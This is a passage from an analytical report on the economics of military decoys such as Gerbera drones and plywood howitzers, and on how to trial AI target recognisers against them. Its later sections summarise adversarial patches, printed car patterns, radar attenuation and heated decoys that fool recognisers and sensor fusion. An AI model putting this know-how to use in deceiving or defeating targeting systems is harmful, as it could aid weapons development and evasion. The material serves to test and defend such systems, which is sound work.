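The estimates may also cover different costs. Espreso's *What is inside cheap Gerbera drone Russia uses as decoy* (2024) describes a drone with just two circuit boards and a foam and plywood body held together with screws and hot glue. Adding up the prices of those parts would give a low figure that leaves out labour and the factory. Neither Army Recognition nor Euromaidan Press explains how it reached its price.

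The drone has also changed. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has chosen to make the Gerbera more expensive, according to Militarnyi's *Range of Up to 1,200 km* (2026). The Gerbera-2's new parts include jam-resistant navigation and a radio modem. The one the agency examined carried a 10-kilogram warhead, while the 25 kilograms usually quoted is a Russian claim about the maximum. Prices from 2025 and late 2026 may therefore be for quite different drones, so a tester should use the whole range of prices.

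### Missiles and interceptor drones

Yuri Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force spokesman, told the BBC that Russia ideally wants Ukraine to fire a missile at "a drone that costs peanuts". A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, and a missile for NASAMS, a shorter-range system, costs slightly over $1 million. Either missile costs at least 100 times as much as even the most expensive Gerbera.

Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that ram their targets or explode beside them. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) gives the lowest price, $1,000. Maurin cites $2,500 for the Sting, a common model, and Air Force Times gives $3,000 to $5,000. By early 2026, the Ukrainian air force credited interceptor drones with a third of the aerial targets it destroyed.

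Interceptor drones often miss, so their cost is best measured per kill, by dividing the price by the success rate. President Zelensky has claimed an average success rate of over 60%, which would mean $5,000 to $8,300 per kill at Air Force Times' prices. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones. That is about one kill for every four sorties, or $12,600 to $21,000 per kill if every sortie used up a drone. Some interceptors probably returned unused, and Zelensky's rate may count only those that reached a target.

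The table gives the cost-exchange ratio for each pairing. It assumes that one missile is enough to destroy a Gerbera.

| Ukraine's weapon | Cost per kill | Gerbera at $500 | Gerbera at $2,000 | Gerbera at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | $3,000,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| NASAMS missile | $1,000,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Interceptor drone, February 2026 rate | $12,600–21,000 | 25–42 | 6–11 | 1.3–2.1 |
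| Interceptor drone, 60% success | $5,000–8,300 | 10–17 | 2.5–4.2 | 0.5–0.8 |

Interceptor drones make each decoy far less profitable for Russia, but Ukraine spends less than Russia only when the cheapest interceptions stop the most expensive Gerberas. Using the same interceptors against a $35,000 armed Shahed costs Ukraine less than the Shahed costs Russia in every case.

Even the February rate is uncertain. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that interceptor drones destroyed over 33,000 enemy drones in March, twice as many as in February, according to CEPA, a Washington research centre. That implies about 16,500 kills in February, eleven times the commander-in-chief's figure. Fedorov's total includes drones destroyed along the front line, where many targets are small and close. The commander-in-chief's figure may leave these out.

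Jet-powered drones are changing the prices again. Ukraine's General Staff says they made up more than two-thirds of the drones that Russia launched in the week to 4 December 2026 (cited in Vivdych, 2026, *A missile designed to be cheap and aimed at jet-powered Geran drones*). The first jet model roughly doubled the Geran's speed, to 300–350 kilometres an hour, and the newest ones cost several times as much as the propeller version (Meduza, 2026, *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones*). *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* puts the cost of shooting one down at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026).

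The Gerbera may be less useful as a decoy for jets. Even the Gerbera-2 cruises at no more than 180 kilometres an hour, so a radar crew could tell it from a jet by speed alone. A decoy that kept up with jets would need a more expensive engine, which would reduce its price advantage.

### What CSIS calculated

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* is the fullest public cost analysis of the drone campaign. It calculates how much Russia spent for each target it struck, rather than a cost-exchange ratio, because the data did not show which weapon Ukraine used against each drone. The data came from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts from September 2022 to December 2024, which covered more than 14,700 attack drones.

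About 90% of the Shahed drones failed to reach a target, so Russia used about ten for each target struck. If a Shahed cost $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate of $20,000 and the more common $50,000, that was $350,000 per target. The cheapest missile by this measure, the Kh-22 cruise missile, cost around $1 million per target struck. But it reached its target 94.6% of the time and carries about twenty times as much explosive as a Shahed, so it was much cheaper per pound of explosive delivered.

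The result depends on two uncertain numbers, the price and the hit rate. One British analyst put the price of a Shahed at about $80,000, which would raise the cost per target to $800,000. The Associated Press's *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 investigation, found that less than 6% of the drones launched since late July had hit a discernible target. At $35,000 per drone, that hit rate implies a cost of at least $580,000 per target. Either change alone leaves the Shahed cheaper per target than the Kh-22, but both together raise its cost to about $1.3 million.

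CSIS also acknowledges that its data did not separate decoys from armed drones. If 40 of every 100 drones were decoys, as in Anokhin's count for December 2025, and each decoy cost $2,000, the 100 drones would cost $2.18 million instead of $3.5 million, or about $218,000 for each of the ten targets struck. This overstates the correction for the whole period, since Russia began producing these decoys only in 2024. Still, a force that mixes in decoys can look less efficient than it is, because an analyst counts every decoy as a failed attack at the price of an armed drone.

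### When almost every shot pays

A defender can have good reason to accept a high cost ratio. The US Navy has fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones worth $2,000. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* argues that this comparison leaves out what the missiles protected, including merchant ships on a route that carried about 10% of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. Saving money can also be dangerous. The destroyer USS Gravely once stopped an anti-ship missile with cheap gunfire, but only after the missile had come within a mile of the ship, which is worth roughly $2 billion.

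Peter Mitchell, a US air defence officer, writes in the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that an army should compare the price of an interceptor with "the loss it prevents". This comparison works well for ballistic missiles, the article's main concern, but less well for decoys. Shooting down an unarmed decoy prevents no loss, but the crew doesn't know whether the target is a decoy when it fires, so it has to weight the possible loss by the chance that the target is real.

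The same calculation works for the side that attacks. In the assumed case, let the drone cost $35,000, like a Lancet. Let a real howitzer be worth $3 million to the side that destroys it, and let each shot at a real one have a 0.5 chance of destroying it. If *p* is the chance that a flagged object is real, the expected gain from a shot is *p* × 0.5 × $3 million. The shot pays in money when

*p* > 35,000 ÷ (0.5 × 3,000,000) ≈ 2.3%.

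An army that considered only money would therefore attack nearly everything its recogniser flagged. Even if 29 of every 30 flagged objects were plywood, each $35,000 drone would return an average of $50,000. By this measure, decoys hardly matter, and neither does having a recogniser that abstains when it should.

### When the stock runs out

The calculation changes if the army has only 20 drones and cannot get more in time. If 95% of the flagged objects are real, as they might be without decoys, 20 shots destroy an average of 20 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 9.5 howitzers. If only 30% are real and the rest are plywood decoys, the average falls to 3.

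| | 95% real | 30% real |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on drones | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Howitzers destroyed (expected) | 9.5 | 3 |
| Value destroyed | $28.5 million | $9 million |
| Gain after paying for the drones | $27.8 million | $8.3 million |

(All figures assumed.)

The army spends the same amount in both columns and makes a large profit in each, but 6.5 howitzers that it would have destroyed are still firing. When the stock of drones is limited, the real cost of using one is the value of what it could have achieved elsewhere. A drone saved for a target that is 95% likely to be real is worth $1.425 million on average, about 40 times what the army paid for it. A drone used on a target that is 30% likely to be real is worth $450,000 on average.

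Saving drones makes sense only if better targets will turn up before the drones are lost or the battle ends. If the army expects only eight good targets, it should keep eight drones for them, or a few more to allow for misses, and use the rest on doubtful targets. An army with plenty of drones should again follow something close to the 2.3% rule.

Interceptor stocks now limit air defence. Hoffmann's *Running Twice as Fast to Stand Still* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the United States had fired an estimated two-thirds of its PAC-3 missiles, the Patriot's main interceptor against ballistic missiles, in the Middle East. American industry was producing 48 PAC-3s a month when CSIS made its cost analysis. Russian industry produces more than 6,000 attack drones a month, according to RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026). A missile's price does not reflect the problem of being unable to replace it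 until next year.

Air defence is limited by flying hours and personnel as well as ammunition. RUSI reports that Ukraine's F-16s have destroyed well over 2,500 Gerans and Gerberas, but are using up flying hours at an unsustainable rate, because each aircraft can fly only so long before it needs months of factory maintenance. Pilots now save missiles by using cannon and cheap rockets, but this doesn't save flying hours. The mobile teams that destroy most of the drones use cheap equipment but need a great many people. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Ukraine was running down its expensive Western interceptors even though it had kept a favourable cost-exchange ratio.

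### Time, positions and attention

Telling a decoy from a real target takes time, and faster drones leave less of it. Mobile teams that once had about a minute to react may now have as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. A 20-second check that fit within the minute would take too long for a team with only six seconds.

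Time also limits the assumed army, though less severely. If only 30% of flagged objects were real, a perfect reviewer would need to check about 67 images to find 20 real howitzers. The 20 drones would then destroy ten howitzers instead of three. But at an assumed minute per image, the last image would be over an hour old when the reviewer finished, and the gun in it might have moved. Ihnat told Associated Press that Russia uses decoys "to scatter our attention". Plywood decoys can do this even if the reviewer rejects them all, because each one takes time to check.

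Defenders also reveal their position when they fire. The Associated Press describes a decoy with a live camera that finds Ukraine's air defences and sends back their location before the drone is lost. Ukraine may then lose a launcher in a later attack because it shot down a foam drone, but nobody would count that launcher as part of the foam drone's cost. On the ground, a drone that attacks a plywood gun may show the enemy where its operators search and how the recogniser behaves.

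Letting a supposed decoy pass can be the most expensive mistake. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Ukraine could not risk letting anything through, although more than half of the drones were decoys. A rough calculation supports this policy for cheap interceptors. Suppose that an armed drone does $1 million of damage on average if not intercepted. At $21,000 per kill, an interceptor drone saves money on average whenever the chance that the target is armed exceeds 2.1%. A $3 million missile would cost more than the damage it prevented even if the target were certainly armed, but governments also consider the lives at risk.

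There are exceptions. According to Mitchell's article, Israel deliberately let through some missiles it judged less destructive during Iran's October 2024 missile attack, to save interceptors. Doing so requires a reliable judgement about each missile. The Gerbera makes such judgements harder because the same shape can now carry a warhead.

### Maurin's two measures

Maurin proposes judging deception by "two measurable things": whether attacking a decoy costs the enemy more than the decoy cost its owner, and whether the trick leaves the deceiver freer to act.

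The first test, whether a decoy costs less than the weapons used to destroy it, is easy to calculate. The plywood howitzer easily passes against a Lancet, and the Gerbera passes against missiles. Against interceptor drones, the Gerbera's result depends on disputed prices. A $2,000 Gerbera passes against a $2,500 Sting, but a $10,000 one fails unless the Ukrainians use more than four Stings to bring it down. A decoy that fails on price may still serve its purpose if it uses up interceptors that Ukraine needed for the armed drones behind it.

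Maurin's false radio call at Pokrovsk shows why the second measure is necessary. The call cost Russia almost nothing, but the Ukrainians learned from it who held the trench. In later fighting, Maurin writes, the unit pretended to hold some ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere, which a cost-exchange ratio would not count as a success.

Freedom of action is much harder to measure, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the decoys. According to Army Recognition, Ukrainian air defence operators reported that a swarm of Gerberas overwhelmed radar coverage and let Shaheds reach a substation near Kryvyi Rih. That is the kind of effect Maurin means, but some of the Shaheds might have got through without the decoys.

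The number of decoys the enemy attacks is a poor measure of how well they protect real guns. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026), an economist's model of fake passwords that reveal computer intruders when used, finds that when intruders can check passwords more easily, they may trigger fewer decoys without attacking fewer real accounts. On a battlefield, a high count could also mislead, because a hundred wrecked plywood guns could mean that the decoys saved many real ones or that the enemy had enough drones to attack everything. A trial can measure the effect directly by running the same search with and without decoys and comparing how many real howitzers survive and how long they can keep firing.

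### Figures to record

The assumed army can collect most of these figures during an ordinary trial. Only the comparison with and without decoys needs a second run.

| Figure | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Price of the decoy | Version, date and source; parts only or delivered to the field |
| Labour | Hours to build, transport, set up and mend each decoy |
| Fate of the decoys | Number set out, attacked and destroyed, for each family |
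| Price of the weapon | Cost per shot, and whether an unused drone can return |
| Stock | Weapons available at the start, and how many arrive each month |
| Shots | Number fired at real targets, at decoys and at other objects |
| Real targets destroyed | Total for a fixed stock, with and without decoys |
| Review | Seconds per image, and the longest queue |
| Delay | Time from first detection to a strike or a decision to hold |
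| Exposure | Launchers, operators or radars that the response revealed |
| Wrongly ignored | Real or armed objects that passed as decoys |

Testers should keep counts of shots at plywood decoys separate from prices. By next year the drone may cost half as much and the Gerbera may have another new engine, but the counts will still be valid, and anyone can use them to recalculate the cost ratio.

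## Running the recognition trial

The assumed army's two figures are not comparable. Its recogniser flagged 90 of 100 real howitzers in the developers' validation pictures and 70 of 100 plywood ones in the field. If the drones in the field were farther from their targets, the recogniser might flag only 75 of 100 real howitzers there, and would then barely be able to tell them from plywood ones. To find out, a tester has to present both kinds under the same conditions.

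### Matched pairs

The crew parks a real howitzer at a site and flies the drone past it. Then they replace the howitzer with a plywood one and repeat the flight with the same camera, height, distance and angle. The spot stays the same because a recogniser can learn the background. If all the real guns stood along tree lines and all the plywood ones in open fields, a high score might only mean that the recogniser had learned to spot tree lines. The plywood gun should go first in half the pairs of flights, so that changing light does not favour either object. With a thermal camera, the crew should also fly pairs at noon, dusk and night, since steel and plywood warm and cool at different rates.

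Suppose that the army runs 100 such pairs and gets the same totals as before. The results within the pairs might look like this:

| All figures assumed | Plywood flagged | Plywood not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real howitzer flagged | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Real howitzer not flagged | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The recogniser got both objects right in only 24 pairs. In another 4, it flagged only the plywood. It does respond to some difference between steel and plywood, because otherwise those 28 pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 24 to 4 would come up less than once in a thousand trials. But in 66 pairs it flagged both objects, and a drone acting alone would have attacked the plywood. The tester should sort those 66 pairs by distance. If nearly all of them come from beyond 800 metres, the army can make the drone fly closer before it decides whether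 to attack.

### How good the copy has to be

Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* lists features that give an inflatable away. It doesn't reflect light the way steel does, it may cast the wrong shadow, and its lightweight barrel needs supporting rods that cast their own shadows. A real tank also gives off heat. A tester can use these features to rank the copies by realism, from a bare outline to one with the right finish, no visible props and a heat source. Changing one feature at a time shows which ones the recogniser relies on. For example, if a better finish raises the share of flagged copies from 20% to 60% and removing the props makes no difference, developers can see that the recogniser responds to the finish but not the props, and work on that.

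The tester is looking for the cheapest decoy that still draws a strike, because an enemy has no reason to build a better one. A trial that uses only excellent decoys would miss it and overestimate what deception costs the enemy.

### Keeping designs out of the training data

Developers often test a recogniser on pictures picked at random from the collection they used for training. With decoys, this overstates how well the recogniser will handle new designs. If the collection holds 50 pictures of each of six plywood guns, a random split puts pictures of all six in both the training and test sets, and the recogniser can pass by having memorised the guns. A tester should instead hold back a whole decoy family, for example by having the developers train on inflatables and ordinary vehicles and then testing on plywood. Repeating this with each family in turn gives a rough idea of how much accuracy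 would drop against a new enemy design.

Holding back a family only works if someone knows what is in the training data, and armies sometimes put stand-ins there on purpose. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the US Army's 4th Infantry Division, describes a week spent training AI models to label "hulks", old vehicles used as range targets, as tanks. This is a reasonable way to rehearse without an enemy tank. But after a few weeks of war a battlefield has plenty of hulks, which the model has been trained to label as tanks and which cost the enemy nothing extra. The trial should therefore include wrecks and count a strike on one as a false engagement.

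The developers may not know everything their model has learned from. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) had to gather and label their own small set of military vehicle pictures for *AutoDetect* because suitable ones are scarce. They write that building military recognisers without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A plywood M777 that has appeared in news reports may already be in a public dataset, with or without the right label. The safest design to hold back is one that the tester has had built for the trial and nobody has photographed before.

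### Real guns in disguise, and harmless objects

The trial needs camouflaged howitzers as well as uncovered ones. Crews in a war cover them with nets and branches, so a recogniser that rejected anything unusual would score very well on decoys but miss most of the real howitzers.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, measured how much disguise affects recognition. They trained a recogniser on 360 pictures of 15 types of undisguised military vehicle. They tested it on 303 photographs from the web of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from other sensors as well as the eye. The score fell from 86.6 on undisguised vehicles to 56.8 on disguised ones.

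The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the recogniser finds more objects, gives fewer wrong answers and draws tighter boxes, so 56.8 does not mean that it found 56.8% of the vehicles. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and clearly visible, so the hard part was telling similar types apart when branches hid the turret or the tracks. The results might well be worse from the air, where finding the vehicle is also hard.

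The team then used image-editing AI to add artificial foliage and nets to training pictures. When a quarter of the training pictures were edited this way, the score on disguised vehicles rose to 69.9, and the score on undisguised ones stayed about the same. Drawing plain black bars across the pictures instead raised the score on disguised vehicles to 62.6, so over 40% of the improvement may have come from practice on partly hidden vehicles. The team seems to have picked the one-quarter mix after comparing results on the test photographs, which would make 69.9 slightly optimistic.

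The experiment did not include decoys, but training a recogniser on half-hidden vehicles may make it more likely to mistake a decoy for a real weapon. It learns to identify targets from fewer visual clues, and a plywood gun has some of them. An army that retrains its recogniser to identify vehicles under nets should therefore run the plywood pairs again.

For a similar reason, the trial should include civilian objects that resemble the target. The assumed recogniser flagged 5 of 100 ordinary objects in validation, but it might do much worse on farm trailers carrying long pipes. The trial also needs hours of empty landscape, because a searching drone passes over far more fields than guns. A recogniser that checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags one empty frame in a thousand will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

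### Patches and paint

Most laboratory work on deceiving recognisers concerns patterns that make them miss an object. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether such patterns would work in a war. They designed patches against three recognisers whose inner workings they knew completely. Adding the patches to pictures by computer reduced detection almost to zero. They then printed the patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects were less of a threat to the US military than academic research implied.

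A patch that works in 99% of video frames could hide a vehicle for much longer than the study suggests. The team calculated that the vehicle would still be visible about once every 3.3 seconds, which is right for 30 frames a second if the patch's success in each frame is independent of the others. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

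The study left decoys for future work, and its reassuring result for patches may not apply to them. The patches failed at height because they need fine detail, which disappears with distance. A plywood howitzer relies on its overall shape, so height could help it by hiding the details that would give it away.

Later research has made such patterns more robust. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern designed to cover a whole car and keep working as the light and viewing angle change. The researchers printed it on stickers for a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs. The average precision of YOLOv3, the recogniser they designed the pattern against, fell from 0.91 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

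Light made a large difference. With an earlier pattern printed for comparison, YOLOv3 scored 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light. A tester who photographed that car only in normal light would have concluded that the pattern worked, even though it looked nearly useless in low light. Low light weakened the new pattern less, with scores of 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light.

The camera was only 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car, so the experiment does not answer RAND's objection about distance. The choice of recogniser also matters. In simulation, the pattern cut YOLOv3's score from 0.53 to 0.02, but two foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) fell only from 0.90 to 0.74 and from 0.94 to 0.67. The team hadn't designed the pattern against either of them, which could explain part of the difference, but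 four other conventional recognisers that it hadn't been designed against still fell below 0.06. An army should therefore be wary of results from older models, whether or not the pattern fools them.

Similar problems arise with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image. When the RAND team simulated metal reflectors on top of vehicles, the recogniser's mAP fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, its mAP rose to 56. The retraining and the test used the same kind of reflector, so the recovery is little evidence of how the recogniser would handle larger or differently shaped ones.

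Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, weakened parts of the radar image where ships appeared. On 100 test images, the mAP fell from 97.9 to 37.2 and the share of missed ships rose from 4% to 41%. False alarms also rose, from about one per 23 images to one per image, so a tester who counted only missed ships would have overlooked much of the damage. The team sees the method as a possible form of jamming, but they altered finished images, using each ship's known position. A jammer would have to produce the same effect in the radar signal.

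| Experiment | How the team tested it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on a Jeep (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues) | Simulated, then printed and filmed from a drone | No single score | Near zero in simulation; no effect above about 100 feet |
| Reflectors on vehicles (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues) | Radar images with simulated reflectors added | 57 | 32; 56 after retraining |
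| Whole-car pattern (Lou and colleagues) | Printed on a 1:24 model | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Weakened ship echoes (Zhang, Qin and Wang) | Real radar images, altered by computer | 97.9 | 37.2 |
| Foliage, nets and covers (Stein and colleagues) | Real disguises in web photographs | 86.6 | 56.8; 69.9 after retraining |

The scores use different scales and different rules for how closely a box must fit, so they can be compared only within a row. All of the teams aimed to hide or disguise a real object. None of them placed a real vehicle beside an inflatable or plywood copy and measured how often a recogniser classified the copy as a real vehicle.

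### More than one sensor

The RAND team recommended combining sensors as a defence, because a pattern that deceives a camera may not affect a radar. How much this helps against decoys depends on the rule for combining the sensors' answers. Suppose the assumed army adds a thermal camera with its own recogniser, and the two recognisers make mistakes independently.

| All figures assumed | Real howitzers flagged | Cold plywood flagged | Heated plywood flagged |
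|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera alone | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Thermal camera alone | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Flag only if both agree | 72% | 14% | 53% |
| Flag if either one does | 98% | 76% | 93% |

Requiring both cameras to agree cuts false detections on cold plywood decoys from 70% to 14%, but the drone then misses 28% of the real guns. Putting a heat source in the plywood undoes most of the benefit. If a detection by either camera is enough, adding the second camera makes the system easier to deceive. A report that a drone "fuses" several sensors is therefore of little use unless it gives the rule for combining them and the results for each type of decoy.

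The sensors' mistakes are probably not independent, because distance and smoke can degrade both images at once. The trial should record each sensor's result as well as the combined result. It should also test decoys that copy one signature at a time, then decoys that copy all of them. Otherwise, the system's success in telling decoys from real targets could depend entirely on one missing signature, such as heat.

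Field measurements of this kind are rare. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness* describes a pilot experiment with camouflage and deception for mortar positions, run because most earlier studies took place in laboratories or simulations and few covered a broad range of modern sensors in real terrain. Engineers continue to add sensors, as in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), but that work aims to find hidden vehicles, and a system that does this well may or may not be good at rejecting decoys.

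For radar systems, the tester should record the step at which the software rejects each decoy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic three-step design. The software first discards areas that obviously contain no target, then separates targets from natural clutter, then names the type of target. A decoy rejected at the last step has still used up processing time. According to the review, these systems still have difficulty in real operational conditions. The RAND study notes that systems in academic papers had reached over 99% accuracy on a standard set of radar pictures of ten vehicle types, but those pictures are already centred and cropped, which removes much of the difficulty.

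Comparing data from radars in different places can also expose false targets. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) reviews many methods of this kind. A false echo that one radar places at a believable position may not match what a second radar receives from another direction. This helps against electronic deception, where no object exists at the reported position, but less against a Gerbera, which is a real object at the position every radar reports.

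### Whether recognisers see through decoys

Based on its interviews, CSIS claims that AI software rejects decoys that deceive the human eye, but it gives no figures. Two incidents seem to contradict the claim, though neither is a direct test.

The Lancet that veered off into a pile of debris in January 2024 had already locked on to the right target, so it failed at tracking. Its software did not detect that the lock had moved to debris, and this failure is worth testing for. A tester could park a plywood gun near a real one and see whether the lock moves to the decoy.

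The second incident is a mid-2026 demonstration by SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones. According to DroneXL, a trade site relying on a New York Times report, the interceptor's AI detected a lightweight replica of a Shahed long before the pilot could have, marked it with a green square and steered towards it. The replica was the intended target, so the system worked as intended, but it treated the replica as a target even though SkyFall had trained it on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions of real Shaheds.

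There are at least two explanations. The system may respond to the general shape of a Shahed, and so might also accept a decoy with that shape. Or it may have learned to accept replicas. SkyFall holds exercises with them and says only that it could never fly enough to train the system fully, which doesn't rule out training it partly on replicas. If the company labelled footage of replicas as Shaheds, it taught its recogniser to accept them, much as the US Army did with its hulks. A few flights with a recogniser trained only on combat videos would help show which explanation is right.

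### What official trials have tested

In September 2026 Ukraine announced the results of its largest test so far of drones that guide themselves to a moving target. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes the conditions (Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven participating companies passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

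Neither the published conditions nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions decoys. The organisers may have used some without announcing it, but the pass mark does not require a drone to tell a real vehicle from a false one, so a drone that chased any moving vehicle could have passed.

This fault is less serious if, as the ministry says, a person still makes the decision to strike, because a decoy then has to fool that person first. The ministry wanted a common test that would let it buy working guidance systems quickly, and the trial provided one. The fault becomes a problem if someone later cites the pass as evidence that the same software can choose targets by itself.

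Even for guidance, three attempts are very few. If a drone hits with probability *h* on each attempt, its chance of getting at least two hits in three is 3*h*² − 2*h*³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time passes 78% of the time. If all seven systems had a true hit rate of 70%, six or more would pass slightly more than half the time. Two hits in three attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 14%, and three in three show that it is above 37%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 80% would take 14 hits in a row.

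The ministry may have better evidence from combat. It says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but that figure excludes failed attempts and hits on the wrong object, and it isn't adjusted for how many more of these drones Ukraine was flying.

Published accounts of other trials include even less about false targets. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target but relied on a map drawn by people. If the map limited where the drone could search, it also limited how many wrong objects the recogniser could encounter, so the size and contents of that area would matter as much as the hit. SkyFall's ground tests included a dark green minivan driving in and out of trees. A pilot marked points near the van, and the system adjusted its aim onto it. The test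 showed that the system could aim at a van, but did not require it to decide whether the van was military.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take practical countermeasures. Decoys are an obvious countermeasure, but the directive doesn't specify how many decoy designs or test flights are needed. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks battlefield AI systems and assesses how well they withstand the attacks.

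Access to test ranges is another limit. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms cannot use sites where they could test their products under field conditions, and that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wanted to change that. A firm without a range will test on whatever pictures it has, so the choice of held-back designs matters even more.

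### How many sightings are enough

Suppose the army shows the recogniser 300 plywood guns and it flags none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the army can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit, which is about 10% for 30 trials.

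When there are failures, the trial gives a range for the true failure rate. The assumed recogniser flagged 70 of 100 plywood howitzers, which is compatible with a true rate from 60% to 78%. A rival system that flagged only 63 of 100 in the same trial would not clearly be better.

These calculations only hold if the sightings are independent, and in recognition trials they seldom are. Three hundred video frames from one flight past one plywood gun are closer to one sighting than to 300. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent sightings by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sightings of each design and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 300 sightings of five designs, *m* is 60. If *r* is only 0.1, the 300 sightings are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 7%. The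 tester has to assume a value for *r* if the trial has no failures, because *r* can't be estimated without them.

The result is even weaker evidence about a sixth design. For that question, each design counts as one trial, because it either fools the recogniser or does not, so there are only five trials. If none of the five succeeded, as many as 45% of all designs could still fool the recogniser, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the five were a random sample of what the enemy might build, but a real enemy would look for the design that works.

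The recogniser would have to withstand 29 designs to bring the limit down to 10%, and 59 to bring it down to 5%. At $600 each, 29 plywood guns cost $17,400, about half the price of one Lancet, although designing 29 guns that really differ would cost more than the plywood. For the same number of flights, showing the recogniser 30 designs ten times each is far more informative than showing it five designs 60 times each.

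The assumed army could run its whole trial at 100 sites. At each site, the crew would place six objects in turn on the same spot and fly the same approach to each. They would record from 2 kilometres down to 300 metres, so that a single flight covers every distance.

| Object (all figures assumed) | Different examples | Sightings | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real howitzer, plain | 10 guns | 100 | Flag |
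| Real howitzer under nets, branches or paint | 10 guns, 10 disguises | 100 | Flag |
| Decoy of a family that was in the training data | 10 designs | 100 | No flag |
| Decoy of a held-back family (two per site) | 20 designs | 200 | No flag |
| Civilian look-alike or wreck | 50 objects | 100 | No flag |

The people operating the drone should not know which object has been placed at the site, and the developers should hand over a fixed version of the software before the first flight. The army also has to decide before the trial what counts as fooling the recogniser, for instance a flag at two or more of a design's ten sites, because anyone selling the drone would have reason to argue for a higher threshold after seeing the results. If none of the 20 held-back designs fools the recogniser, the army can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of similar designs would.

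## Checking whether confidence survives deception

A recogniser that mistakes a plywood howitzer for a real one does less harm at a confidence of 0.55 than at 0.95, because whoever acts on the lower number has reason to doubt the identification. The flights in the recognition trial can show whether confidence is low or high when the recogniser makes this mistake, as long as the tester saves the confidence for every sighting.

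### What 95% means once there are decoys

In validation, the hypothetical recogniser flagged 90 of 100 howitzers and 5 of 100 ordinary objects, so 90 of its 95 flags (95%) were correct. If its average confidence on flagged objects is also 0.95, it is well calibrated on those pictures.

Then the enemy sets out one plywood howitzer for every real one. The recogniser flags 90 of 100 real guns and 70 of 100 plywood ones, so only 90 of 160 flags (56%) are real. With three plywood guns for every real one, the share falls to 90 of 300 (30%). If a flagged plywood gun scores as high as a flagged steel one, the recogniser still reports 0.95 every time. (Counting the ordinary objects as well would lower both shares by less than two percentage points.)

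Bayes' rule shows where the drop comes from. The odds that a flagged object is real are

(real guns ÷ false objects) × (share of real guns flagged ÷ share of false objects flagged).

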